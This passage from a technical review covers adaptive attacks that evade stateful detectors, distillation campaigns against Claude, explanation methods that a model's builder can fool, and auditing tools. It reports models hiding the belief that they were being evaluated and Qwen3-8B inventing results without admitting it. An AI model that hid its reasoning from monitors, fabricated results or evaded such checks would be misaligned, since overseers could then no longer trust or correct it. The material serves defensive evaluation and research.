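In every row, at least one adaptive attack reached a 99% success rate. The malware detector is the closest of these to the company's traffic classifier, and one ordinary attack already beat it 91% of the time. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 63% to 95% of the time when Blacklight and PIHA were used together on the small photographs. At typical prices for online services, the extra queries added between less than $1 and about $18 to the cost of an adversarial example.

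Feng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it found an adversarial example, even if the detector rejected some of its queries. An operator who investigated those rejections might still have noticed the attack, but would have had to pick them out from the false alarms. Blacklight's default false-alarm rate was 0.2%, or about 2,000 alerts per million harmless queries. A stricter setting raised the rate to 0.9%, or about 9,000 alerts per million, and every adaptive attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

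Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, show that a trade-off of this kind is hard to avoid. They analyse a simple detector that rounds each feature to the nearest whole number and flags a query if the result matches an earlier one. Take a single feature, with random variations from the attacker that have a standard deviation of 0.5. About 31.7% of those variations are larger than 0.5, which is enough to move a value from the middle of one rounding interval into another. The detector's limit is then

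detection rate ≤ 1 − 0.317 × (1 − false-alarm rate).

The detector can catch at most 68% of the attack queries without raising false alarms. Accepting a 10% false-alarm rate raises that limit only to 71%. When Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million images, higher detection rates also always came with more false alarms.

The trade-off also depends on how much ordinary queries differ. Two unrelated photographs rarely match, but a company's backup software may produce almost the same network flow every night. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) warns that harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar, which makes comparing them one by one unreliable. A false-alarm rate measured on photographs is therefore a poor guide to the rate the company would see on its own traffic.

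A newer detector also uses the order of the queries. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), the class probabilities a model returns during an attack are correlated over time, which helps separate attacks from harmless queries that happen to be similar. The detector reached a 100% detection rate on four standard attacks, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%. If 6% of all harmless requests caused alerts, the service in the earlier example would get about 60,000 false alerts a day.

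Stateful detectors cannot catch an attacker's search for an adversarial example if it is run on a copy of the target model or a similar model. *AdvQDet* (2024) describes this as another kind of black-box attack. The target may receive only the finished example, with no earlier variations to compare it with. This is one reason to look for people copying the model.

### Monitoring for model extraction

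*PRADA* (2018) introduced a monitor that measures how far each new query from a client is from that client's earlier ones. These distances tend to follow a bell curve for natural inputs, but often don't for artificial queries designed to copy a model. PRADA needs no information about the model's training data and works with any type of model.

A later monitor called SEAT looks for pairs of very similar queries. Hooda and colleagues report that it can force an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) concludes that PRADA and SEAT are good at detecting large numbers of structured queries but may fail when the attacker imitates ordinary use.

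In 2026, AI companies disclosed copying on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using its Claude models' answers to train their own:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million |

Anthropic linked the three campaigns to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a typical prompt, the user asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, as any customer might. The sign of an attack was tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and aimed at the same narrow ability. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

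Later disclosures suggest that limits on each account may not be enough. 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026) reports Anthropic's accusation that people linked to Alibaba had 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy legitimate user might have. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports much heavier use of each account. At its peak, traffic that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A simple volume limit could catch many of these accounts but would probably miss most accounts with 26 exchanges a day.

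US security agencies recommend monitoring several signals at once. The joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory on *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) lists unusual ratios of use to subscriptions, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large business. The agencies also ask model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their records, because a distillation campaign is spread across all of them and each may see only a small part.

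These cases show that monitoring can uncover extraction, but they don't show how much of it goes undetected. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents the most notable cases the company disrupted, so it can't be used to estimate a detection rate. The published totals also don't show how many innocent accounts the monitors flagged.

许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that one of Anthropic's newer defences, a two-stage classifier for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, a million harmless requests could still lead to as many as 1,000 mistaken blocks. These can cost customers money, because Anthropic now charges for requests that such a safeguard blocks.

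Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that early evidence suggests the company's new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. That estimate can cover only the copying that Anthropic knows about, so it would miss any distillers who have learned to look like ordinary customers.

### What a count of blocked requests can mean

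Many dashboards show how many requests a filter has blocked. The count combines two quantities:

blocked requests = hostile requests × detection rate + harmless requests × false-alarm rate.

With the numbers from the base-rate example, the filter blocks 10,094 requests on an ordinary day. Here is what happens to the count when something changes:

| What changes | Requests blocked | Change in count | Attacks missed |
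|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,094 | none | 5 |
| The number of attacks doubles | 10,188 | +0.9% | 10 |
| The false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.1% | 11,094 | +9.9% | 5 |
| A stricter filter has 98% detection and 2% false alarms | 20,096 | +99% | 2 |
| Attackers find a disguise and detection falls to 10% | 10,009 | −0.8% | 90 |

A slight rise in false alarms changes the count about ten times as much as a doubling of attacks. On the worst day, when 90 attacks get through, the count is the lowest in the table.

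Some of the missing context is easy to add. The total number of requests shows whether flagged interactions rose only because the service was busier. Google's Model Armor dashboard has such a total, and operators can also separate its results by policy template. Google Cloud defines flagged interactions as those that violated a policy the customer configured, so their number can also rise because the customer changed the policy. The dashboard should therefore mark every change to the filter on the chart. The team can also run the old and new versions of the filter on the same saved requests to see how much of a rise the new version explains.

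Counting distinct senders also helps, because one frustrated user who resubmits a harmless request 500 times adds as much to the total as 500 attackers who each send one.

Analysts can estimate how many blocked requests were hostile by reviewing a random sample. If they check 1,000 of the 10,094, they should find about nine attacks. Scaling up gives an estimate of 95, with a standard error of about 30. That estimate is rough, but it would be enough to show that nearly all the blocked requests were harmless.

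Missed attacks are harder to measure, since a random check of 1,000 requests that passed the filter would have only about a 0.5% chance of including one of the five. A better method is to send the filter known attacks, marked in the logs so that they don't affect the other counts. If the filter normally catches 190 of 200 planted attacks and one day catches only 20, the operator knows that detection has failed badly, even if the number of blocked requests has barely changed. The planted attacks have to use the same disguise as real ones, so the team should add new examples whenever an analyst confirms an attack that the filter missed.

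## Do explanation views help to find a compromised model?

An explanation view shows what contributed to a model's output. A company could use one to flag attacks automatically, diagnose a problem after an alarm, or reassure an operator that the model's decisions have a sensible basis. Automatic flagging has the best experimental results, though an attacker who knows about the detector may be able to evade it. Explanations are less useful for diagnosing a fault that nobody suspects, and they can give false reassurance.

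### How SHAP, LIME, occlusion and saliency maps work

SHAP takes the difference between a model's output for one input and its average output, and divides that difference among the input's features. Suppose the traffic classifier uses only two features, duration and packet count. For one suspicious flow, the average probability of "malicious" depends on which of the flow's real values the model receives:

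| Real values the model receives | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Duration only | 0.20 |
| Packet count only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.90 |

If the software adds the packet count first, the probability rises by 0.30, from 0.10 to 0.40. If it adds the packet count after the duration, the probability rises by 0.70, from 0.20 to 0.90. The SHAP value of the packet count is the average of those two increases, 0.50. The same calculation gives 0.30 for the duration. The two SHAP values add up to 0.80, the total rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

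With more features, SHAP averages over every order in which the software could add them:

SHAP value of feature *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

Here *S* is the set of features added before *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the average output when only the features in *S* have their real values. Fifty features have about 10¹⁵ possible sets, so the software estimates the result from a sample. It usually fills in the missing features with values from other flows, which can produce combinations that never occur in real traffic.

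The other three methods are simpler:

- LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the answers, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. For images, LIME removes whole patches of pixels at a time.
- Occlusion covers one patch of an image after another and records how far the model's score falls. If covering the wheels cuts the score for "car" from 0.9 to 0.3, the wheels mattered.
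- A saliency map shows the gradient of the class score for each pixel, meaning how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Computing it requires access to the inside of the model, whereas LIME and occlusion need only the model's answers.

These methods describe how an output depends on an input, but none of them detects an attack by itself. A person or another program has to decide whether the pattern is suspicious.

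### Flagging attacks from SHAP patterns

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, trained a program to detect adversarial images from explanations of a classifier's output. They expected these explanations to be unusual because attacks tend to change fragile patterns that help a classifier predict but that people don't notice, and to leave sturdier features, such as a car's wheels, in place.

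For each image, they calculated how much every neuron in the classifier's second-to-last layer contributed to every class. Ordinary images of the same class had similar patterns of contributions. When an attack made the classifier label a photograph of a car as a cat, the pattern combined two of the five strong rows typical of cars with part of a cluster typical of cats.

The detector reached an AUC of about 97% on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, meaning it scored an adversarial image higher than an ordinary one about 97% of the time. It also did well on kinds of attack missing from its training data. An earlier detector that used a network's raw internal activity had done much worse on unfamiliar attacks.

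But an AUC does not specify the false-alarm rate, which largely determines whether a detector is usable when attacks are rare. Fidel and colleagues also trained the detector on adversarial examples made by attacking the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector could search for an image that fools the classifier but has an ordinary SHAP pattern. Tramèr's argument about detectors that judge each input separately applies here too.

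Such a detector looks for altered inputs. It might miss a poisoned model because it learns only from that model's explanations. The SHAP dissimilarity measure in SPATIAL rose when the researchers flipped training labels, but they had a clean model for comparison.

### Explanations of poisoned images

Ottun tested whether LIME, SHAP and occlusion could help diagnose poisoning in a model that sorts photographs of litter into six categories. Two attacks altered between 10% and 40% of the data, one by blurring the images and the other by hiding extra data in them (steganography).

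The model was 70% accurate without poisoning and between 52% and 67% accurate with it. Poisoning more of the data did not always lower accuracy further. Steganography cut accuracy to 52% when it affected 10% of the data, but only to 67% when it affected 40%.

For ten images in each category, Ottun measured the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the poisoned pixels in each explanation. Ottun treats a higher value as a sign that the explanation method identifies poisoned data better.

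| Method | Average for blurring | Average for steganography |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Occlusion | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| SHAP | 0.17 | 0.10 |

By this measure, LIME and occlusion did better than SHAP, although SHAP performed well on metal objects. Ottun writes that the values were larger for steganography than for blurring and suggests that they could give clues about the type of attack. However, the average values were larger for blurring with all three methods.

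These numbers are hard to turn into advice for an operator. A coefficient of 0.35 doesn't give the share of poisoned images that LIME would help someone find, or the number of clean images that would look equally uneven. Ottun notes that the methods require prior knowledge of the possible attacks and may not reveal the root cause. They also take a lot of computing, which matters on a drone, the setting Ottun had in mind.

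### Processor load as a poisoning signal

Ottun's alternative, AntiVenom, monitors the devices that train a model together and uses no explanations. It records measurements such as processor load, memory use and temperature. The idea is that poisoned data forces larger corrections to the model during training, which changes how the device works. In a preliminary experiment, a small computer ran hotter and took longer to train the model as the share of poisoned data rose.

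AntiVenom looks for moments when the level of a measurement changes abruptly, and divides their number by the training time to get a change rate. It then calculates:

threshold = |change rate when idle − change rate when training on clean data|

device score = |change rate of this device − threshold|.

A score above the threshold is suspicious. For example, suppose a device has 2 changes a minute when idle and 6 when it trains on clean data, so the threshold is 4. If poisoning raises the rate to 10, the score is 6 and the device looks suspicious. A clean device with a rate of 6 scores 2 and passes.

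But the rule fails whenever the idle rate is more than half the clean training rate. For example, if the idle rate is 4 and the clean training rate is still 6, the threshold is 2, but a clean device scores 4. In the experiments, Ottun trained ordinary classifiers on the scores, and these can learn a better cut-off.

Ottun tested AntiVenom on ten Raspberry Pi computers with the same litter dataset. The attacks were blurring, steganography, covering part of an image and flipping labels. They affected 5% to 30% of the data on one, four, seven or all ten devices. The experiments covered federated learning, where each device trains its own copy of the model and sends the updates to a server, and split learning, where the devices run the early layers and the server runs the rest.

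| Information given to the classifiers | Federated learning | Split learning |
|---|---|---|
| Device score only | 76% | 80% |
| Device score, change rate, and the shared model's accuracy and loss | 80% | 72% |

These figures are the average accuracy of two classifiers at detecting whether a device was poisoned. On a second dataset, of traffic signs, the device score alone gave 80% accuracy with split learning. If the tests with one, four, seven and ten poisoned devices were equally common, always answering "poisoned" would be right 55% of the time. The device score therefore seems informative, but roughly one verdict in five would be wrong.

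An explanation view could still be useful where the accuracy panel is not. When only one of the ten devices was poisoned, the federated model's accuracy stayed between 69% and 73%, compared with 73.6% for a clean model. An operator might not notice such a small drop, and it would not show which device to inspect.

These results don't show that device measurements are better than explanations, because Ottun did not run both on the same test and the experiment with explanations produced no detection rate to compare with 76% or 80%. AntiVenom's clearer advantage is that it can run during training without access to the model or the data.

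Ottun also assumes that attackers cannot tamper with the measurements. The method works best on devices with a single job, because other software changes the processor load too. Poisoned devices still stood out when Ottun ran 4, 8 or 12 background processes, but the readings for label flipping were inconsistent. The method would probably work less well for a company that trains its traffic classifier on a shared server.

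### Faults that explanations miss

Someone who controls the model can build it to produce misleading explanations. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this by adding a detector that could tell real records from the artificial inputs that both methods create. The model based its decisions on race or gender for real records, but used harmless features for artificial ones.

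LIME and SHAP explain a model mainly from its outputs on artificial inputs, so their explanations listed the harmless features as important while the model's decisions on real people remained discriminatory. The attack worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

A dishonest supplier could use the same design to sell the company a traffic classifier that lets certain malicious flows through while giving explanations that look sensible. An attacker who can only add flows to the training data would find this much harder, because the trick depends on the model's structure.

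An explanation can also miss the problem when nobody has tampered with it. In *Post hoc Explanations May be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on irrelevant cues planted in the data, such as a blurred background. Such a cue resembles a backdoor trigger, although it need not come from an attacker. They then tested explanation methods that score the parts of an input, look for human concepts, or rank the most influential training examples.

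The explanation methods were ineffective when the user did not already know the cue, especially when the cue was hard to see. Methods that score parts of the input also sometimes pointed to a planted cue in models that did not rely on it. An analyst could therefore miss a real fault or investigate one that doesn't exist.

If a model has a backdoor, its explanation of an ordinary flow can still look normal because the trigger is absent. An operator will see the trigger's effect only by opening the explanation of a flow that contains it, which is unlikely among 1,000,000 flows a day without some other clue.

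An explanation is much more useful if a threat report describes the trigger. For example, analysts who suspect an odd combination of packet counts can look up flows with that combination and check whether the packet counts account for most of the push towards "benign". But they can test such a specific suspicion more directly by changing the packet counts and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

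### Explanations as reassurance

There is some basis for treating a clear saliency map as a good sign. Researchers had noticed that the maps of networks trained to resist attacks often look like the object in the image, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured this resemblance. For an input *x* and a saliency map *g*, they define

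alignment = |⟨*x*, *g*⟩| ÷ ‖*g*‖,

where ⟨*x*, *g*⟩ is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products and ‖*g*‖ is the length of *g*. They define robustness as the distance from *x* to the nearest input that the model classifies differently.

In a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, alignment and robustness are equal. For example, if the score is twice the second feature and the class changes when the score reaches zero, the input (3, 4) has a score of 8 and a saliency map of (0, 2), so the alignment is 8 ÷ 2 = 4. An attacker would have to lower the second feature by 4 to change the class, so the robustness is also 4.

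Subtracting 6 from every score leaves the saliency map and the alignment unchanged, but the score for (3, 4) is then only 2, and lowering the second feature by 1 is enough to change the answer. The original classifier is four times as robust as this one, even though their maps are identical.

Real networks are even further from the simple case. Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks of varying robustness on MNIST and fine-tuned a larger network on ImageNet with seven strengths of a robustness penalty. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both datasets, but levelled off on MNIST. The link was weaker in networks that behaved less linearly.

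An operator can't conclude much from one map, because the result concerns medians over many images and compares versions of the same network. Alignment also depends on how the software represents the image, including its colour space and scaling. A network that resists small changes may still contain a backdoor with a large, obvious trigger.

People may be reassured by a chart they misunderstand. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed 11 data scientists as they worked with interpretability tools, including SHAP, and surveyed another 197. Participants often trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Operators without data science training might well do worse.

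Designers of explanation views often aim to increase trust. Chatzimparmpas (2025), in *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, categorises 542 published visualisation techniques for this purpose and counts 196 of them (36%) as not evaluated. An evaluation could also mislead if it measured only whether trust increased, because a view that increases trust in a compromised model makes the compromise harder for an operator to find. A better test would give people both sound and compromised models and measure whether they trust only the sound ones.

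### Text readouts of internal activity

A score for each word explains little about what a language model does over a long task. Anthropic's researchers have instead trained models to describe internal activity in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models. One turns an activation, a list of numbers from inside the model under study, into a short text. The other tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone, and training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction.

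During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the readouts revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't write this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their case studies with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents outperformed the alternatives and could succeed without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned. This test is closer than any of the image experiments to finding a compromised model with an unknown fault.

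But the training does not explicitly reward true descriptions. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still explain it wrongly. For example, "the folder with the torn corner" may be enough to find a file without describing anything in it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which readouts picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on activations, still classified the same activations better than the readouts did.

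In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested readouts on tasks like those an investigator would face. In one, a broken tool made a clerical task impossible, and the small model Qwen3-8B sometimes invented a result without admitting it. Readouts from the invented passage could contain phrases such as "mock license records". But the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of their readout tool.

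In another test, they asked whether a misleading hint had caused the model's wrong answer. None of their attempts to improve the tool clearly helped, and they suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. That would seriously limit diagnosis, since an investigator often wants to know whether the model would have behaved the same way without a suspicious input.

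More training does not reliably help. Every ability tracked improved over the first 100 rounds, but some then declined while the reconstructions kept getting better. Rewarding true claims for a short period at the end of training made the readouts more accurate, but doing so throughout made them vague. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead trained the tool to describe the range of activations that a text could fit, which slowed the growth of made-up claims in three families of models.

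Reading every token of a long transcript also takes too much compute, so Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over longer stretches. Averaging helped with invented results, because signs of the invention were present throughout the passage, but it made a secret word harder to recover, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply. Averaging could likewise hide a backdoor that leaves only a brief trace.

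Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey sees a growing need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. UK officials are cautious about AI monitoring in general, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many techniques as new, with limits that researchers do not understand well.

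Monitoring a model's internal activity has become more urgent because the main alternative may be getting less effective. Many existing monitors check the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, which leaves these monitors less to check.

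## How far can a measured robust accuracy be trusted?

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under attack. Most published figures depend on which attacks the testers ran. An input counts as robust if those attacks fail, even if a better one would have worked, so the figures are often too high. Even a correct figure may not hold for a different attacker or different traffic.

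### One flow, three measurements

A small decision tree from Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, is simple enough to check by hand. With invented traffic features added, its rules are:

- If the flow lasts up to 10 seconds, it is malicious when it carries up to 5 kilobytes and benign otherwise.
- If the flow lasts longer than 10 seconds, it is malicious when it carries up to 8 kilobytes and benign otherwise.

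Suppose a malicious flow lasts 12 seconds and carries 7 kilobytes, so the tree labels it correctly. The size of a change to the flow is the largest change to any one feature, with one second counting the same as one kilobyte. Shortening the flow by 2 seconds and adding 1 kilobyte is therefore a change of size 2.

The minimum perturbation is the smallest change that makes the model wrong:

*r*(*x*) = smallest distance *d*(*x*, *x′*) for which *F*(*x′*) ≠ *y*.

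It is zero if the model is already wrong. For this flow it is just over 1, because the attacker only has to push the size above 8 kilobytes.

An attack searches for such a change. If a tester's attack alters only the duration, it will find that cutting 2 seconds works. This shows that *r*(*x*) is at most 2, but a smaller change might also work. With a limit of 1.5, this attack fails and the flow counts as robust, although 1.1 kilobytes of padding would get it through.

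A proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. With a limit of 1, the altered flow must last between 11 and 13 seconds and carry between 6 and 8 kilobytes. The tree classifies every flow in that range as malicious, so no attack within the limit can succeed.

Over a whole test set, with ε as the limit:

- robust accuracy = share of inputs for which *r*(*x*) > ε
- certified accuracy = share of inputs for which someone has proved that *r*(*x*) > ε

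It follows that

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any particular attack.

A proof can understate a model's robust accuracy. For decision trees that classify by majority vote, the method of Calzavara and colleagues accepts a range of inputs only if more than half the trees give the same answer throughout it. If three trees each make a mistake in a different corner of the range, the majority is right everywhere, but the method can't confirm this without splitting the range into smaller pieces. For seven ordinary trees trained on diabetes data, the method proved a robust accuracy of 63.0%, while an exact calculation gave 64.9%.

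Robust accuracy can rarely be calculated exactly for neural networks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that the calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, and that proofs often greatly underestimate robustness unless developers trained the network with proof in mind. For networks trained that way, the lower bound from proof and the upper bound from attacks can nearly meet. The RobustBench leaderboard lists one with 32.24% proved robust accuracy and 32.64% under attack, which leaves very little doubt about the true value. But this network classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly, while most others on the list get over 80%.

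Some scores, such as CLEVER, estimate the minimum perturbation without running an attack. The next section covers them.

### Why a gradient attack can fail on a weak model

Most attacks on neural networks follow the model's gradient. Gradient masking occurs when the gradient is zero or misleading even though adversarial examples exist nearby. The decision tree is an extreme case because a tiny change to a flow almost never changes the tree's output, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. A gradient attack would leave every flow unchanged, and a dashboard would report a robust accuracy equal to the clean accuracy.

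Neural networks can have the same problem when they are very confident. Suppose a network's internal scores are 200 for "malicious" and 0 for "benign". The probability of "benign" is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual loss becomes zero too, so the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing both scores by 100 doesn't change any of the network's decisions, but it raises the probability of "benign" to 12%, so the gradient is no longer zero and the attack works.

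Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, demonstrated this on a published defence for CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used earlier. Nearly all of the defended model's gradient values were zero, and the standard attack PGD didn't work. Dividing the model's scores by a constant was enough to get a much more accurate estimate of its robust accuracy.

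One-step attacks such as FGSM can overstate a model's robustness even without masking, because a single step can miss an adversarial example when the best direction changes along the way. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a defended network that is 60.44% accurate under FGSM and 48.10% accurate under AutoAttack, a much stronger test. The neural network in the SPATIAL traffic trial was 71% accurate under FGSM, so its true robust accuracy could be much lower.

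### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that testers would not have to tune an attack for every model. It combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the usual loss. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, then continues from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD with a different loss, called DLR, which aims at up to nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake.
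- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients. It has 5,000 queries per input.

The DLR loss avoids the problem of overconfident scores. If *z*ᵧ is the score of the correct class,

DLR = −(*z*ᵧ − highest score of any other class) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score).

If the class scores are 200, 150 and 100, and the correct class has the highest, DLR is −(200 − 150) ÷ (200 − 100) = −0.5. Dividing every score by 100 leaves it at −0.5. The formula needs at least three classes, and the version that targets a chosen class needs at least four, so neither suits a classifier that only separates malicious from benign.

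An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 defences under each attack. The top row shows adversarial training, in which a model is trained on adversarial examples generated during training.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, DLR loss | FAB | Square | All four | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2018) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
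| Neural level sets (2019) | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| k-winners-take-all (2020) | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| A new training loss (2020) | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

A tester who ran only Auto-PGD with the usual loss would have ranked the lowest-ranked defence first, although the other attacks show that it has no robustness. Against k-winners-take-all, FAB failed completely and Square Attack worked best.

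Croce and Hein re-tested 49 models from recent papers with AutoAttack and measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one. For that model, the result was within 0.03 percentage points of the reported figure. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. Some of the original researchers had overestimated their models' robustness even though they had tried to follow published testing guidelines.

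Defences that add randomness to the model did no better. Croce and Hein adapted the attacks by averaging over 20 runs of the model at each step, and seven of nine published robust accuracies fell by more than 10 points, including one that fell from 47.6% to 9.9%.

### What the RobustBench leaderboard shows

RobustBench ranks defended image classifiers by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for them. It assumes the attacker knows everything about the model. For CIFAR-10, the main ranking lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, written as 8/255.

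Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of model that tend to defeat standard attacks without being more robust: models with zero gradients, models that behave randomly, and models that run their own optimisation for each input. These exclusions make the ranking more reliable, but AutoAttack is a poor guide to the robustness of the excluded models. The tree-based traffic classifiers in earlier sections would be excluded because of their gradients.

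In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Its developers had trained it with 300 million extra synthetic images. An undefended network on the same list had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, names the same top model.

The leaderboard's best robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 42.66%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 26% to 64% for defended models with a limit of 4/255. So even the best image classifiers fail on a large share of inputs under changes that people would hardly notice.

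Some entries' scores fell when testers used attacks beyond AutoAttack. The MeanSparse model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. Its score fell to 73.10% under an attack that replaced part of the model with a smooth approximation so that gradients could pass through.

Another entry adds a neural ODE to an existing defended network. The original network had 66.56% robust accuracy, and the modified one seemed to reach 71.28%. But when testers attacked the modified network with adversarial examples made against the original, its robust accuracy dropped to 64.20%. The neural ODE had made the model harder for AutoAttack to test, but probably no more robust.

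### Attacks adapted to a defence

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts the history of adaptive attacks. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking. They got around all seven. Tramèr and colleagues later examined 13 defences published between 2018 and 2020 and broke every one.

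AutoAttack can fail against a new kind of defence that gives every real class a spare one. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies these defences. For example, a model has both a "cat" and a "spare cat" class, and the software reports either as "cat". During training, the model learns to put adversarial images of cats into the spare class.

Some defences add a spare class for each real one and count "spare cat" as "cat". AutoAttack alters an image to push the score for "cat" below that of another class. The easiest way is to raise the score for "spare cat", so the attack appears to succeed but the final answer is still right. Yu and colleagues instead lowered both scores at once, which pushed the image towards a different animal. Against one leading defence, robust accuracy fell from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52% under their attack.

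More computing time would not have fixed AutoAttack's overestimate. On a related model, AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 56.80% using about 4,900 steps, while the adapted attack measured 35.60% with 100 steps and 26.42% with 1,000. Yu and colleagues write that AutoAttack "certifies" the 58.61% figure, but their own result shows that no attack can certify robust accuracy.

### Signs that an attack has failed

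Testers can often spot a failed attack before anyone designs a better one. In a 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues advise testers to use adaptive attacks, try a varied set, and verify that each attack has converged, meaning that further steps no longer help (summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026). AutoAttack also flags results that may be unreliable. RobustBench shows these flags beside its models, and the neural ODE entry has one.

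The tests by Croce and Hein suggest several warning signs:

- Nearly all gradient values are exactly zero.
- Attacks that should perform similarly give very different results, like the 89.48% and 0.00% in the table.
- An attack without gradients beats those that use them, as with k-winners-take-all. This sign isn't conclusive, because Square Attack did at least as well as the other three on all nine models for MNIST's handwritten digits, including adversarially trained ones.
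- Unusually large steps work best. In their experiments, this mostly happened with defences that masked gradients.

Running an attack for many steps is weak evidence that it was thorough. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often stops improving after a few steps, so running it for 1,000 steps may add nothing.

These signs would not reliably expose the spare-class defence, because its gradients were usable but led the attack toward the wrong goal. Noticing this required understanding the defence.

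### When the ranking depends on the size of the change

Even a well-tested figure applies to only one perturbation limit. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, recommend drawing a robustness curve, which shows the share of inputs that an attacker can turn into mistakes at each limit ε, meaning those with a minimum perturbation of ε or less.

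They compared small CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways. Expressed as robust accuracy, their results were:

| Limit | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Wide margins plus adversarial training | Wide margins for several distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

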